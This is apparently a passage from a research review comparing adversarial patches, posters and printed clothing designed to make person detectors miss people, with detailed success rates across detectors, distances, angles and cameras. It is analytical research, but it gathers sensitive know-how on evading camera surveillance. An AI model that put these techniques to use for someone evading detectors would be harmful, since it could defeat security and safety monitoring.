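Here $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training data, $R$ is the expected loss on new data, $c$ measures how many different models the method could produce, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability $1-\sigma$. For a patch, Huang and colleagues count both photographs and detectors as training data, so they try to raise $N$ by adding variations of each, and to lower $c$ by masking.

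The bound assumes that the $N$ examples are independent draws from the population of interest. An attacker may have hundreds of photographs but only one detector. Suppose the numerator is 10 and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 independently drawn detectors, the square root is 0.1, which is a useful limit. With one detector it is 3.2, which is useless as a limit because the loss can't exceed 1.

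More photographs can't make up for the missing detectors. If an attacker draws $m$ detectors at random and tests a fixed patch on $n$ new photographs with each, the variance of the average loss is roughly

$$\frac{v_f}{m} + \frac{v_x}{mn}$$

where $v_f$ is the variance between detectors and $v_x$ the variance between photographs. Let $v_f$ be 0.04 and $v_x$ be 0.09. With one detector and 600 photographs, the total is 0.0402. Raising the number of photographs to 10,000 only lowers it to 0.0400, while using five detectors with 600 photographs each lowers it to 0.0080.

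Random versions of YOLOv5 don't count as new detectors in this calculation. They share the same trained weights, architecture and training data, so a thousand of them provide a lot of evidence about YOLOv5 and its near copies but little about Faster R-CNN. The remedies may still improve transfer, but the evidence for that is the measured AP, not the bound.

Cao and colleagues offer a different bound to support their claim that their attack transfers to unseen detectors and datasets. The bound shrinks as the number of training images grows and does not depend on the number of detectors. It can therefore limit overfitting to the training images, but it doesn't cover a change of detector.

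### Optimising on several detectors

Adding real detectors is the more direct way to enlarge the sample. Wu and colleagues optimised patches on several models together. They also tried a sequential method, continuing to optimise their finished YOLOv2 patch on the Faster R-CNN model R50-FPN. The table shows AP for each approach.

| Tested on | Grey | YOLOv2 patch | R50-FPN patch | Both together | YOLOv2, then R50-FPN |
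|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 22.6 | 17.5 | 18.9 |
| R50-FPN | 50.0 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| R50-C4 | 45.9 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 31.6 |

The patch optimised on both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN beat the R50-FPN patch on every detector in the table, but it beat the YOLOv2 patch only on R50-C4, by about one point of AP. On YOLOv3, which was not used to optimise either patch, adding R50-FPN to YOLOv2 weakened the attack, raising the detector's AP from 18.1 to 39.0. Continuing to optimise the YOLOv2 patch on R50-FPN alone made it worse on every detector, including R50-FPN.

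Wu and colleagues also optimised a patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN together. With this patch, AP on YOLOv3 was 29.8, still much worse for the attacker than the 18.1 from a patch optimised on YOLOv2 alone, even though the optimisation now included YOLOv3.

The way they combined the losses may explain this. The "both together" scores are close to those of the R50-FPN patch on every detector except YOLOv2, so R50-FPN may have largely determined the pattern. Their formula adds the losses from all candidate boxes without weighting the detectors. If one detector contributes 1,000 boxes and another contributes 100, each with a loss of 0.5, the first supplies 500 of the total loss of 550, and the optimisation will mostly fit the patch to that detector. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found in *Ensemble-Based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* that normalising the weights of the individual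 models was critical to the success of ensemble attacks.

In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show the effect of combining models in different ways more clearly. They optimised patches that resembled ordinary pictures against either one YOLO model or five, then tested them on three detectors not among these five. With the five models, they tried minimising either the average or the highest of the models' scores.

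| Patch | AP on YOLOv5 | AP on Faster R-CNN | AP on SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 81.86 | 61.75 | 72.05 |
| YOLOv4 alone | 45.11 | 47.32 | 56.91 |
| Five YOLO models, average score | 35.72 | 42.07 | 54.57 |
| Five YOLO models, highest score | 56.46 | 49.40 | 61.08 |

With the average score, the group's patch beat the patch from YOLOv4, the best single model, by 9 points on YOLOv5, 5 on Faster R-CNN and 2 on SSD. The gains were smaller outside the YOLO family, but the YOLOv4 patch also had much less effect there. Measured against a grey patch, the group's patch had a 26% larger effect than the YOLOv4 patch on YOLOv5, 36% larger on Faster R-CNN and 15% larger on SSD.

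Patches trained against the highest score among the five models did worse on all three detectors than patches trained on YOLOv4 alone, probably because each update then acts on only one of them.

The gain on Faster R-CNN also depended on what the patch depicted. When Zhou and colleagues optimised on the same five models but made the patch resemble a sunflower instead of a person, AP on Faster R-CNN was 45.96, only 1.4 points lower than with YOLOv4 alone.

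*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why optimising an attack on a group of models can help it transfer. An attack is more likely to transfer if it is close to the best attack on each model in the group, and if small changes to it barely affect the loss. The second condition resembles Demontis and colleagues' point about stable losses, since an attack that depends on a narrow dip in one model's loss may fail on a model where the dip is in a slightly different place.

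*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN in pairs and all together. YOLOv5 with Faster R-CNN was the best pair. Using all three lowered AP further but took much more computation, so the study used the pair. This pair has a one-stage and a two-stage detector, which fits the idea that variety matters more than number. But only one pair, YOLOv5 with SSD, came from a single family, so the comparison is too small to establish a rule.

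### Changing the loss

A different loss can also improve transfer without a second detector. Cao and colleagues combine T-SEA's three remedies with their product loss, which targets box overlap as well as the detector's scores. They also pad some training photographs so that people look smaller. The table gives results for patches optimised on YOLOv2, averaged over eight datasets, most of them recorded from cars. "Missed" is the percentage of images in which at least one person has no box touching them.

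| Tested on | Random patch: AP / missed | T-SEA: AP / missed | Cao and colleagues: AP / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 83.15 / 22.14 | 63.96 / 31.67 | 56.35 / 35.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 82.50 / 23.07 | 53.39 / 26.03 | 27.00 / 47.46 |
| SSD | 84.00 / 18.21 | 57.28 / 35.18 | 35.64 / 49.50 |
| YOLO11 | – | 54.74 / 40.47 | 44.46 / 45.12 |
| RT-DETRv2 | – | 49.91 / 33.35 | 29.85 / 42.16 |

On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered AP by 29 points more than a random patch did, but raised the share of images with a completely missed person by only 3 points. Most of its apparent transfer to that detector came from displaced, duplicated or less confident boxes. The newer attack raised the share of images with a completely missed person by 24 points.

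The new attack also outperformed T-SEA on a transformer, RT-DETRv2, but YOLOv2 is the most favourable case. Averaged over the eight known detectors that Cao and colleagues used, AP on RT-DETRv2 fell from 58.3 with T-SEA to 50.0 with the new attack, and the missed share rose from 39.1% to 43.2%. They give no random-patch result for this detector.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the loss. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the loss, and the full product transferred best, but all four included the overlap, so the comparison can't isolate what the overlap adds. The padding may matter as much as the loss, and they chose how often to apply it by its effect on transfer. On the ordinary photographs of INRIA and COCO, where people appear larger, detectors missed a smaller share of people under the new attack than under T-SEA in 5 of 16 comparisons, even though the new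 attack's AP was better in all five.

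## Tests with posters, screens and cardboard figures

Unlike a digitally pasted patch, a printed one has to be captured by a camera, and the printer, the light and the angle of the board all change how it appears in the image. To study these effects, some researchers build a rig, a fixed arrangement of camera, figure and patch that lets them change one thing at a time.

Bagley and colleagues note that physical tests without a rig vary in the person's pose and clothing, the scene, the light, and the position, size and angle of the patch. If someone films one patch in the morning and another in the afternoon, any difference in their scores may be due to the light. A rig keeps the pose, position and light the same while the patch changes. But it doesn't reproduce folding cloth, a walking person or a busy street, so a patch that does well on a rig may still fail on a shirt.

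### Posters at 15 places

Wu and colleagues printed ten patterns as posters and photographed a person holding each one in 15 places. In each place they took four photographs per poster, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They also took 30 photographs without a poster, for a total of 630. Three of the posters were controls: a white one, the Seurat crop, and an upside-down copy of the YOLOv2 patch.

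An attack counted as a success only if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if it drew a box that covered less than half of the person.

The YOLOv2 patch lowered AP more than any other poster, but the effect varied widely between detectors. The posters barely affected R50-FPN, although the YOLOv2 patch had cut its AP from 82.2 to 21.5 in the digital test. Poor transfer can't fully explain this, because Wu and colleagues had optimised at least two of the posters on R50-FPN itself, and even those had little effect on it.

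FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, though Wu and colleagues had never optimised a patch on it or on any other detector without anchors. It was more vulnerable than R50-FPN even though their version of FCOS uses the same type of feature extractor. Wu and colleagues suggest that FCOS does worse when a poster covers the centre of the person, because it scores how close each pixel is to the centre of an object. However, the control posters also covered the centre and did not fool FCOS, so the pattern must matter as well.

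The upside-down copy did poorly, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the patch exploits specific behaviour the detector has learned. The YOLOv2 patch also worked on FCOS, so the two detectors probably share at least some of that behaviour.

Another poster showed a YOLOv2 patch optimised on the INRIA photographs instead of COCO. The patch had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to the other detectors. The choice of training photographs can therefore widen the transfer gap in print as well as on screen.

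Small differences between the posters' success rates mean little. Each poster appears in 60 photographs, so one with a true success rate of 50% could easily score between 37% and 63%. The uncertainty is even larger than this, because four photographs taken at the same place are not independent tests.

### Paper dolls

All the patches lost some of their effect between the digital test and the posters. Wu and colleagues considered three possible reasons:

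- The camera changes the image through pixelation, compression and other processing.
- Digital pasting leaves artefacts around the edge of the patch, which help the attack.
- A large printed poster looks different from the digital file.

Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by printing 20 COCO photographs and laying small paper patches on the printed people. They photographed the dolls, and YOLOv2 missed them only slightly more often than it missed people with posters. The small prints were faithful copies of the files, so they concluded that the imaging process causes most of the patches' loss of effectiveness.

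The dolls are good evidence against blaming the large posters, but they don't separate the other two explanations. Neither a poster nor a paper patch on a paper doll has a digital edge, so if edge artefacts had helped the digital attack, both physical versions would have lost that help. Printing photographs with the patch already pasted in digitally would have separated the two explanations. Wu and colleagues report the dolls' results only for YOLOv2, so the experiment can't show whether printing harms transfer more than it harms a white-box attack.

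### Light and angle

Later studies tested individual causes of the patches' loss of effectiveness. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) lit a table of household objects and a picture of a person with a lamp whose colour and brightness they could control. They used a patch designed to suppress every detection in the scene, then tried to reproduce each change of light digitally.

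The printed patch stopped working when the room was lit so brightly, with the camera's exposure fixed, that parts of the image turned pure white. YOLOv3 then scored as well as it did without a patch. Darkening the room made little difference to the printed patch. The digital patch worked equally well at every simulated brightness.

Coloured light also produced a large discrepancy between the digital and physical tests. In one example, YOLOv3's mean AP over all the objects was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's strength. This happened even though Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to find the digital settings that best matched the real light. Randomly changing the brightness during optimisation may therefore prepare a patch poorly for a real room.

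Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, studied angle and distance. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per object. They then predicted the attack success rate in two ways. In one, they pasted a transformed copy of the patch into an image, as most digital tests do. In the other, they reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from photographs and placed the patch on the object's surface. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

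| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m, 45° or more | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| All photographs | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

In close-up views from the side, the pasted patch appeared to succeed 60% of the time, while the printed one almost never did. Across all the photographs, pasting overestimated the success rate by only 6 percentage points, because it gave underestimates in other views. The reconstruction was much more accurate up to 3 m but overestimated the attack's success beyond that, at distances where many surveillance cameras would record people.

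The printed patch worked well from the side at 1–3 m, so a steep angle alone does not explain its failure close up. Each row combines several objects, and the mix may differ between rows. The target was an image classifier that the attacker knew, so these figures are evidence about pasting as a method and do not measure how often a person detector would miss someone.

### One scene, six cameras

Even when an attacker has guessed the right detector, a patch's effect may depend on the camera. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scenes, with one participant carrying a patch and another without one, using two cameras and four phones. The detector's confidence score for the person without a patch stayed fairly stable across devices, but its score for the person carrying the patch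 varied considerably.

The likely cause is the image signal processor, the part of a camera that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. It removes noise and adjusts colour and contrast, and each manufacturer does this differently. Wei and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate this processing and used it while optimising the patch. They alternated between adjusting the patch to strengthen the attack and adjusting the simulated camera settings to weaken it, so that the finished patch would work under many settings.

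The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Each figure comes from 20 photographs, so one photograph is worth 5 points.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues' patch, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
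| Wei and colleagues' full patch | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Thys and colleagues' patch hid its carrier in seven of 20 photographs from the Canon and in none from the iPhone. A group with only one of these cameras could have judged the patch a partial success or a complete failure, depending on which camera it had.

Most of the new patch's lead over Thys and colleagues' patch, 52.5 of 78 points, comes from something other than the camera model. Averaged over the six cameras, Thys and colleagues' patch succeeded 17.5% of the time, the new patch without the camera model 70%, and the full version 95.8%. The detector could account for some of those 52.5 points. Wei and colleagues optimised and tested their own patches on a YOLOv5 model that they had fine-tuned on INRIA, but they do not state in their main text which detector the older patches were optimised on. If they used the published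 version of Thys and colleagues' patch, which was optimised on YOLOv2, they were comparing a transfer attack with a white-box one.

Wei and colleagues also write that camera processing weakens attacks, but their own digital results suggest the opposite. Thys and colleagues' patch had a success rate of 19.7% on the original images and between 22.9% and 38.3% under four simulated camera settings. The rate also rose with random noise, but the patch's lead over the noise grew in all four settings. Camera processing can evidently strengthen a patch as well as weaken it, which makes Wu and colleagues' explanation for the loss on paper less certain.

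T-SEA's near-total failure is partly due to how attacks were scored. In the digital test it lowered AP to 21.2, compared with 37.7 for Wei and colleagues' patch, yet it hid fewer people. Part of the drop in AP came from extra boxes on the same person. In the physical test, Wei and colleagues counted any box as a failed attack, even one around half of the body. Wu and colleagues would have counted some of those boxes as partial successes.

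### A screen on cardboard figures

Bagley and colleagues built the most tightly controlled test setup for person detectors. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they put a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and characters, so they could change the patch without reprinting it or moving anything. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as controls.

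Each patch's score was the detector's highest score in each frame, averaged over all frames. This average allows a fair comparison of patches, but it does not measure how often a patch succeeds, so a patch with a lower average may still hide the figure in fewer frames.

At most distances and angles, the two superpixel patches lowered the score more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. This supports the claim that coarse patterns are better preserved on camera, at least on the known detector.

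The results were also erratic. The detector's confidence in the figures fell with distance even when the screen was black, and the patches' effect usually shrank too, but at some distances a patch's score jumped sharply. The patches only roughly followed the pattern that Bagley and colleagues expected, which was to work best from straight ahead and get steadily worse towards the sides. Some still worked at extreme angles. Bagley and colleagues suspect the cause was losses in the camera and the surrounding light. Since results varied this much even in a laboratory, a demonstration from one distance and one angle is very little evidence that a patch will keep working as the wearer moves.

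A screen may also give the attacker advantages over a printed shirt. It produces its own light, so a shadow does not darken the pattern as it would on cloth. It can also show colours that a printer can't, so Bagley and colleagues left the printability term out of their optimisation.

### Transfer results left out of print

Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on unseen detectors, but left out the scores because they were "not good enough to be reported". They add that the drop in effectiveness from digital to physical tests makes poor transfer worse, and call the problem "crucial, but tangential" to their work on scale.

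Their admission is some of the most informative evidence on physical transfer. In digital tests, the same superpixel patches had lowered the average AP of seven unseen detectors to between 56 and 59, compared with about 90 for random noise. The effect on the rig was still too weak to publish, despite excellent conditions with a bright, flat pattern, a motionless figure and steady light. A digital transfer score of this size is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a printed pattern will affect an unfamiliar camera.

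Bagley and colleagues do not name the detectors used in these physical tests or give any numbers, so it is unknown how badly the patches failed. "Not good enough" could mean no effect, a small effect, or one too erratic to interpret, so it would be wrong to record the result as a transfer rate of zero.

The omission also affects how to read other papers. Suppose ten groups test printed patches on unseen detectors. Three find a success rate of 60% and publish it, and seven find 5% and leave it out. The published results average 60%, but all ten average 21.5%. Nobody knows how many results are left out, since few papers mention them.

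Once a group has filmed a patch, it can run the same frames through any number of detectors without printing or filming anything again, so the extra work is not a good reason to leave out other detectors. Yet Yan and colleagues, who tested TriPatch digitally on every pairing of eight detectors, report their physical trials without comparing detectors. They ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, never more than 1.5 m from the camera. Wei and colleagues had 720 photographs from six cameras but named only one detector. Neither group says that it tried others and failed, so their physical results are not evidence of either good or poor transfer.

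### Forty-eight detectors in a simulator

A simulator can vary the scene and still test every patch in the same set of lighting conditions and positions. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, put 13 published patterns for evading person detectors into CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran 48 detectors on the images. They rendered 7,200 images for each attack, covering ten kinds of weather, eight horizontal directions and five distances. They had not designed a new attack, so they had less reason to leave out failures.

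The success rate is the share of the detector's recall that the pattern removes. If a detector finds 80% of people without the pattern and 72% with it, the rate is 10%. Most attacks on person detectors stayed below 20%, and some rates were negative, meaning the detector found more people with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that an eye-catching pattern may make its wearer easier to detect. YOLO models, RTMDet and a transformer called DDQ were among the hardest to fool.

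These low rates do not measure the transfer gap. The 48 detectors include YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 but not YOLOv2, so a YOLOv2 pattern such as Thys and colleagues' patch has no white-box score in the same simulated weather. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference from the original papers to both the newer detectors and the harder conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances from a test on YOLOv7, the attacks became noticeably stronger, although that check used results from a study of vehicle camouflage.

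AdvTexture was the strongest of the 13 patterns. It is designed to cover a whole garment so that a camera captures part of it from any side.

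## Tests with people wearing the pattern

Unlike a board or a screen, a shirt folds, and the wearer's arms can hide part of the pattern. Turning hides more of it. If a print extends 60° around a roughly cylindrical chest on each side of the breastbone, its far edge reaches the outline of the body after a 30° turn. After a 90° turn, half of the print is out of sight, and the rest looks less than a third as wide as the whole print did from the front.

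The detector also has more chances to find a person walking in a video than a person in a single photograph, because each frame shows the pattern with different folds and from a slightly different angle.

### Two early shirt studies

After their poster test, Wu and colleagues tested eight printed garments. They photographed a person wearing each one in ten places, from the front and back at two distances. This gave 40 photographs per garment, and control photographs in ordinary clothes brought the total to 360. Five of the patterns were optimised on YOLOv2 alone and three on several detectors. As with the posters, the confidence threshold was a raw score of zero for YOLOv2 and, for every other detector, the value that best balanced precision and recall on COCO.

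Sweatshirts with patterns optimised on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time. This rate comes from 40 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The sweatshirts did not work well against other detectors. Average precision (AP) made all the garments look more effective than the success rate did, because detectors that found the wearer often drew several fragmentary boxes, which lowers AP.

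FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to the posters, but it was resistant to the clothes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training photographs than a poster does. If they are right, a poster test can overstate how well a pattern will transfer once someone wears it.

Xu and colleagues optimised one T-shirt pattern on YOLOv2 and another on Faster R-CNN, and tested each shirt on the detector its pattern was optimised on. They used a phone camera to record 24 test videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore a shirt with the pattern, and set the threshold at 0.7. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

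| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 18% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues' method without cloth deformation | 37% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues' method with cloth deformation | 57% | 47% |

Modelling the cloth clearly helped here, although it had made Wu and colleagues' shirts worse. The YOLOv2 shirt succeeded more often indoors (64%) than outdoors (47%), and it reached 59% with people and places not in the training videos. It worked well up to about 20° from straight ahead and 4 m from the camera, but its success rate fell sharply at 30°. The rate was 63% when the wearer ran on the spot but 32% when the wearer sat down, which hid more of the print.

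All of these worn results are white-box. The transfer results in the same paper come from digital tests, in which a pattern optimised on one detector succeeded in only 10% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 13% on YOLOv2. Modelling the cloth raised the white-box rates but not the transfer rates, and Wu and colleagues also found that it did not improve transfer.

### From one patch to a whole garment

A camera to one side of the wearer captures only part of a patch on the chest. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch does not fully solve this, because the camera may capture parts of several copies and no complete one. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdvTexture, a repeating pattern designed so that every part works by itself. The method treats a small tile as if its opposite edges were joined and takes crops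 from random positions, including across the joins. It optimises the tile so that any crop lowers the detector's scores, which lets a tailor cut the cloth anywhere.

Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly in a circle 2 m from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Over the full turn, YOLOv2's AP was 99.5 for clothes with Thys and colleagues' patch, 99.6 for clothes covered in copies of that patch, and 35.9 for clothes with AdvTexture. AdvTexture's success rate was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the sides, where less cloth was visible. The average success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 was 89% for an AdvTexture dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, and 9% for clothes in random colours.

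Later digital tests also found that attacks succeeded more often when the pattern covered more of the body. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) varied which parts of a computer-generated person carried their pattern. On Faster R-CNN, the detector known to the attacker, the success rate was 23% with the pattern on the upper body alone, 47% with the arms added, and 84% with the arms and thighs added. In *AdvTiles*, repeating the T-SEA pattern over a whole outfit raised its success rate on YOLOv5 from 41% to 95%, while random camouflage had little effect.

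Hu and colleagues also give average success rates for AdvTexture clothes of 74% on YOLOv2, 70% on YOLOv3, 93% on Faster R-CNN and 86% on Mask R-CNN. These appear to be white-box rather than transfer results, because the method optimises a separate texture for each target detector. The paper reports that the clothes still had some effect on other detectors, but it lists transferability as a limitation and calls it "not very good".

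Cheng and colleagues designed DePatch to address a related weakness, that an ordinary patch may fail when a hand covers part of it. The method resembles T-SEA's masking but makes random blocks of the patch transparent during optimisation instead of covering them. Three people wore the patterns on posters fixed to their T-shirts or as complete garments, with 108 frames for each condition. A frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.5 or its box had an IoU below 0.5 with the person.

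The known detector appears to be YOLOv2 in all of these tests. The table gives success rates averaged over a dress and two kinds of shirt.

| Condition | AdvTexture | DePatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 78% | 100% |
| 3 m | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 m | 33% | 86% |
| Both hands over the pattern | 55% | 86% |
| Full turn | 81% | 96% |
| Outdoors | 63% | 69% |

At 3 m, the two patterns had indistinguishable success rates, but at 4.5 m one worked more than twice as often as the other. The posters' success rates varied even more with distance. Thys and colleagues' patch succeeded in 12% of frames at 1.5 m, 59% at 3 m and none at 4.5 m.

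Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the DePatch pattern sometimes makes the detector draw a "person" box in the wrong place. Their scoring counts this as a successful attack, even though an operator watching the screen would still know that a person was there.

The DePatch paper tests transfer only digitally. Cheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is strong within the YOLO series and within the R-CNN series but weaker between them. Their scores only partly support this. The table gives AP, where a lower score means a stronger attack. "Repeating" is the version designed to cover clothes.

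| Patch and known detector | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, YOLOv2 | **20.06** | 32.09 | 60.41 | 55.00 | 53.70 |
| Repeating, YOLOv2 | **24.64** | 27.94 | 52.65 | 39.99 | 51.47 |
| Single, Faster R-CNN | 34.99 | 25.67 | 39.37 | **22.88** | 25.93 |
| Repeating, Faster R-CNN | 43.92 | 50.53 | 50.27 | **28.76** | 35.34 |

The repeating pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN fits the conclusion, since it works better on Mask R-CNN than on any YOLO model. But both patterns optimised on YOLOv2 are weaker on YOLOv5 than on either R-CNN model, and the single Faster R-CNN patch is as strong on YOLOv3 as on Mask R-CNN. These differences are also harder to interpret because there was no control patch for the unseen detectors.

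### Worn clothes on unseen detectors

*UV-Attack* combines a pattern generator with a three-dimensional model of a moving person, so that the optimisation covers many poses. Its abstract reports a success rate of 92.7% on the known detector, which the paper calls both Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, and 49.5% on YOLOv8, an unseen detector. Both figures come from digital tests, but under different conditions. The 92.7% is for varied poses and counts any box with an IoU below 0.5 as a miss. The test behind the 49.5% used a fixed pose and an IoU limit of 0.1, which makes it harder for an attack to count as successful. The rate on the known detector in that fixed-pose test was 98.4%, about 49 points higher than on YOLOv8.

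Li and colleagues also made a long-sleeved top and trousers and filmed people wearing them. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the success rate was 82% on the known detector and, among unseen detectors, 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR. Mask R-CNN, however, is closely related to the known detector. The clothes did relatively poorly on SSD. On YOLOv8, the success rate of the worn clothes varied noticeably with the threshold. The paper's text gives no single figure for it, and the 49.5% is not a substitute.

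The white-box result also varied between tests. It was 80% to 84% in three one-minute videos of a hallway, a lawn and a library, but 92% to 98% in six other scenes, with 100 frames from each and distances of 1 to 5 m. Changing the scene or filming session can therefore change the result by more than the 4-point difference between the known detector and Mask R-CNN.

A pattern's success also depends on who wears it. Li and colleagues used a short video of the intended wearer to adapt their pattern to that person. When they tested a pattern optimised for one person on another, the success rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and movement. A garment may therefore work less well on a different wearer, even if the camera runs the detector used to optimise the pattern.

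*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports the most extensive worn test on unseen detectors among these studies. The researchers optimised a pattern for a shirt, trousers and hat against YOLOv3. They used whole sequences of a simulated walking person and gave extra weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. They then filmed a person wearing the printed outfit from 12 directions, twice indoors and twice outdoors, with the wearer starting 3 m from the camera. This gave 48 clips of about 180 frames (three seconds) each.

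A frame counted as a success for the attacker if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box had an IoU below 0.1 with the person. Both limits are stricter than those in most of the earlier tests. The table gives the average share of successful frames.

| Detector | Digital | Worn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (known) | 94.7% | 86.2% | −8.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% | −10.9 |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% | −3.9 |
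| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% | −18.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% | −28.3 |
| Average of the four unseen | 89.7% | 74.4% | −15.3 |

The gap between the known detector and the average unseen one grew from 5 points in the digital test to 12 in the worn test. The digital results also predicted poorly which detector would resist the real clothes. Deformable DETR was more vulnerable than SSD and YOLOX in the digital test but the most resistant of the five in the worn test.

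These are high transfer rates for real clothing, but the camera angle makes them hard to interpret. The camera looked down at about 65°, and detectors may miss people at that angle whatever they are wearing. In the study's digital tests, the success rate of weak patterns rose steeply with the camera's elevation. One attack went from 7% at 40° to 53% at 70°, and another from 21% to 58%. Either these patterns work better from above or the detector misses more people. The study gives no results for ordinary clothes in the filmed test, so I would not attribute all of the 62.8% rate on Deformable DETR to the pattern.

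The steep view may also explain why removing the hat reduced the worn success rate on YOLOv3 from 86.2% to 61.7%, since a hat takes up more of the visible body when the camera is overhead. The researchers suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to find a person, which is also plausible. Removing the cloth simulation from the optimisation had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 56.6%. That supports Xu and colleagues' view that modelling real cloth helps, although this comparison too covers only the known detector.

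A detector can still catch the wearer even when the pattern works in most frames. In the sequence-level clothing study, the outfit evaded YOLOv3 throughout only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%). A single detection in three seconds might be enough to alert a guard. The study does not report whole-clip evasion for the unseen detectors, which detected the wearer in more frames.

Comparisons between these studies are risky even when they test the same pattern on the same detector. With YOLOv3 as the known detector and an IoU limit of 0.1, AdvTexture had a digital success rate of 8.4% in *UV-Attack* and 80.7% in the sequence-level clothing study. The difference in viewpoint is a more likely reason for this gap than the difference in confidence thresholds. *UV-Attack* describes camera elevations of up to 30°, while the clothing study used 40° to 70°. The two studies also applied the pattern to different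 computer-generated bodies. The thresholds would have had the opposite effect, because the clothing study used the lower one, which makes evasion harder.

### High success rates without a named detector

In the physical trials by Yan and colleagues, volunteers wore TriPatch as a 24 cm square. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m and from straight ahead, and somewhat less well at 30° to either side. Each condition had only 20 trials, so small differences mean little. The paper describes 1.5 m as far-range observation, but a camera mounted 3 m above the ground is further than that from an adult's chest even when the person stands directly beneath it.

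The paper does not name the detector used in these trials, so it is unclear from them whether wearing the patch would hide anyone from a detector the attacker has not seen.

When worn, the camouflage in *AdvTiles* had a success rate above 90% at most angles around the body. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which shows that the detector could find people in similar clothes. However, the main text does not name the detector used in this test or give the number of wearers or frames. The paper's results for YOLO26, FCOS and other unseen detectors come from digital tests.

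The distance results in *AdvTiles* are also digital. The optimised pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m, while random camouflage's rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. The optimised pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29, a larger drop than the fall in its own success rate.

### The worn tests compared

The table covers only tests in which people wore real patches or clothes. A blank in the last column means the paper's main text reports no such test on an unseen detector.

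| Study | Worn item | Known detector | People and images | Distance | Confidence threshold | Success on known detector | Success on unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Shirts and sweatshirts | YOLOv2 | One person, 40 photographs per garment | Two distances, not given | Raw score of 0 for YOLOv2 | About 50% | Poor, no figures in the text |
| Xu and colleagues | T-shirt | YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN | Several people, 24 videos | Varied | 0.7 | 57% or 47% | |
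| Hu and colleagues (AdvTexture) | T-shirt, skirt and dress | Apparently each detector tested | Three people, 192 frames per garment | 2 m | Average over 0.1 to 0.9 | 70% to 93% | Some effect, "not very good" |
| Cheng and colleagues (DePatch) | Shirts and dress | Apparently YOLOv2 | Three people, 108 frames per condition | 1.5 to 4.5 m | 0.5 | 91% on average | |
| Li and colleagues (UV-Attack) | Long-sleeved top and trousers | Faster R-CNN | Not given for the transfer test | Not given for the transfer test | 0.5 | 82% | Mask R-CNN 78%, Deformable DETR 65% |
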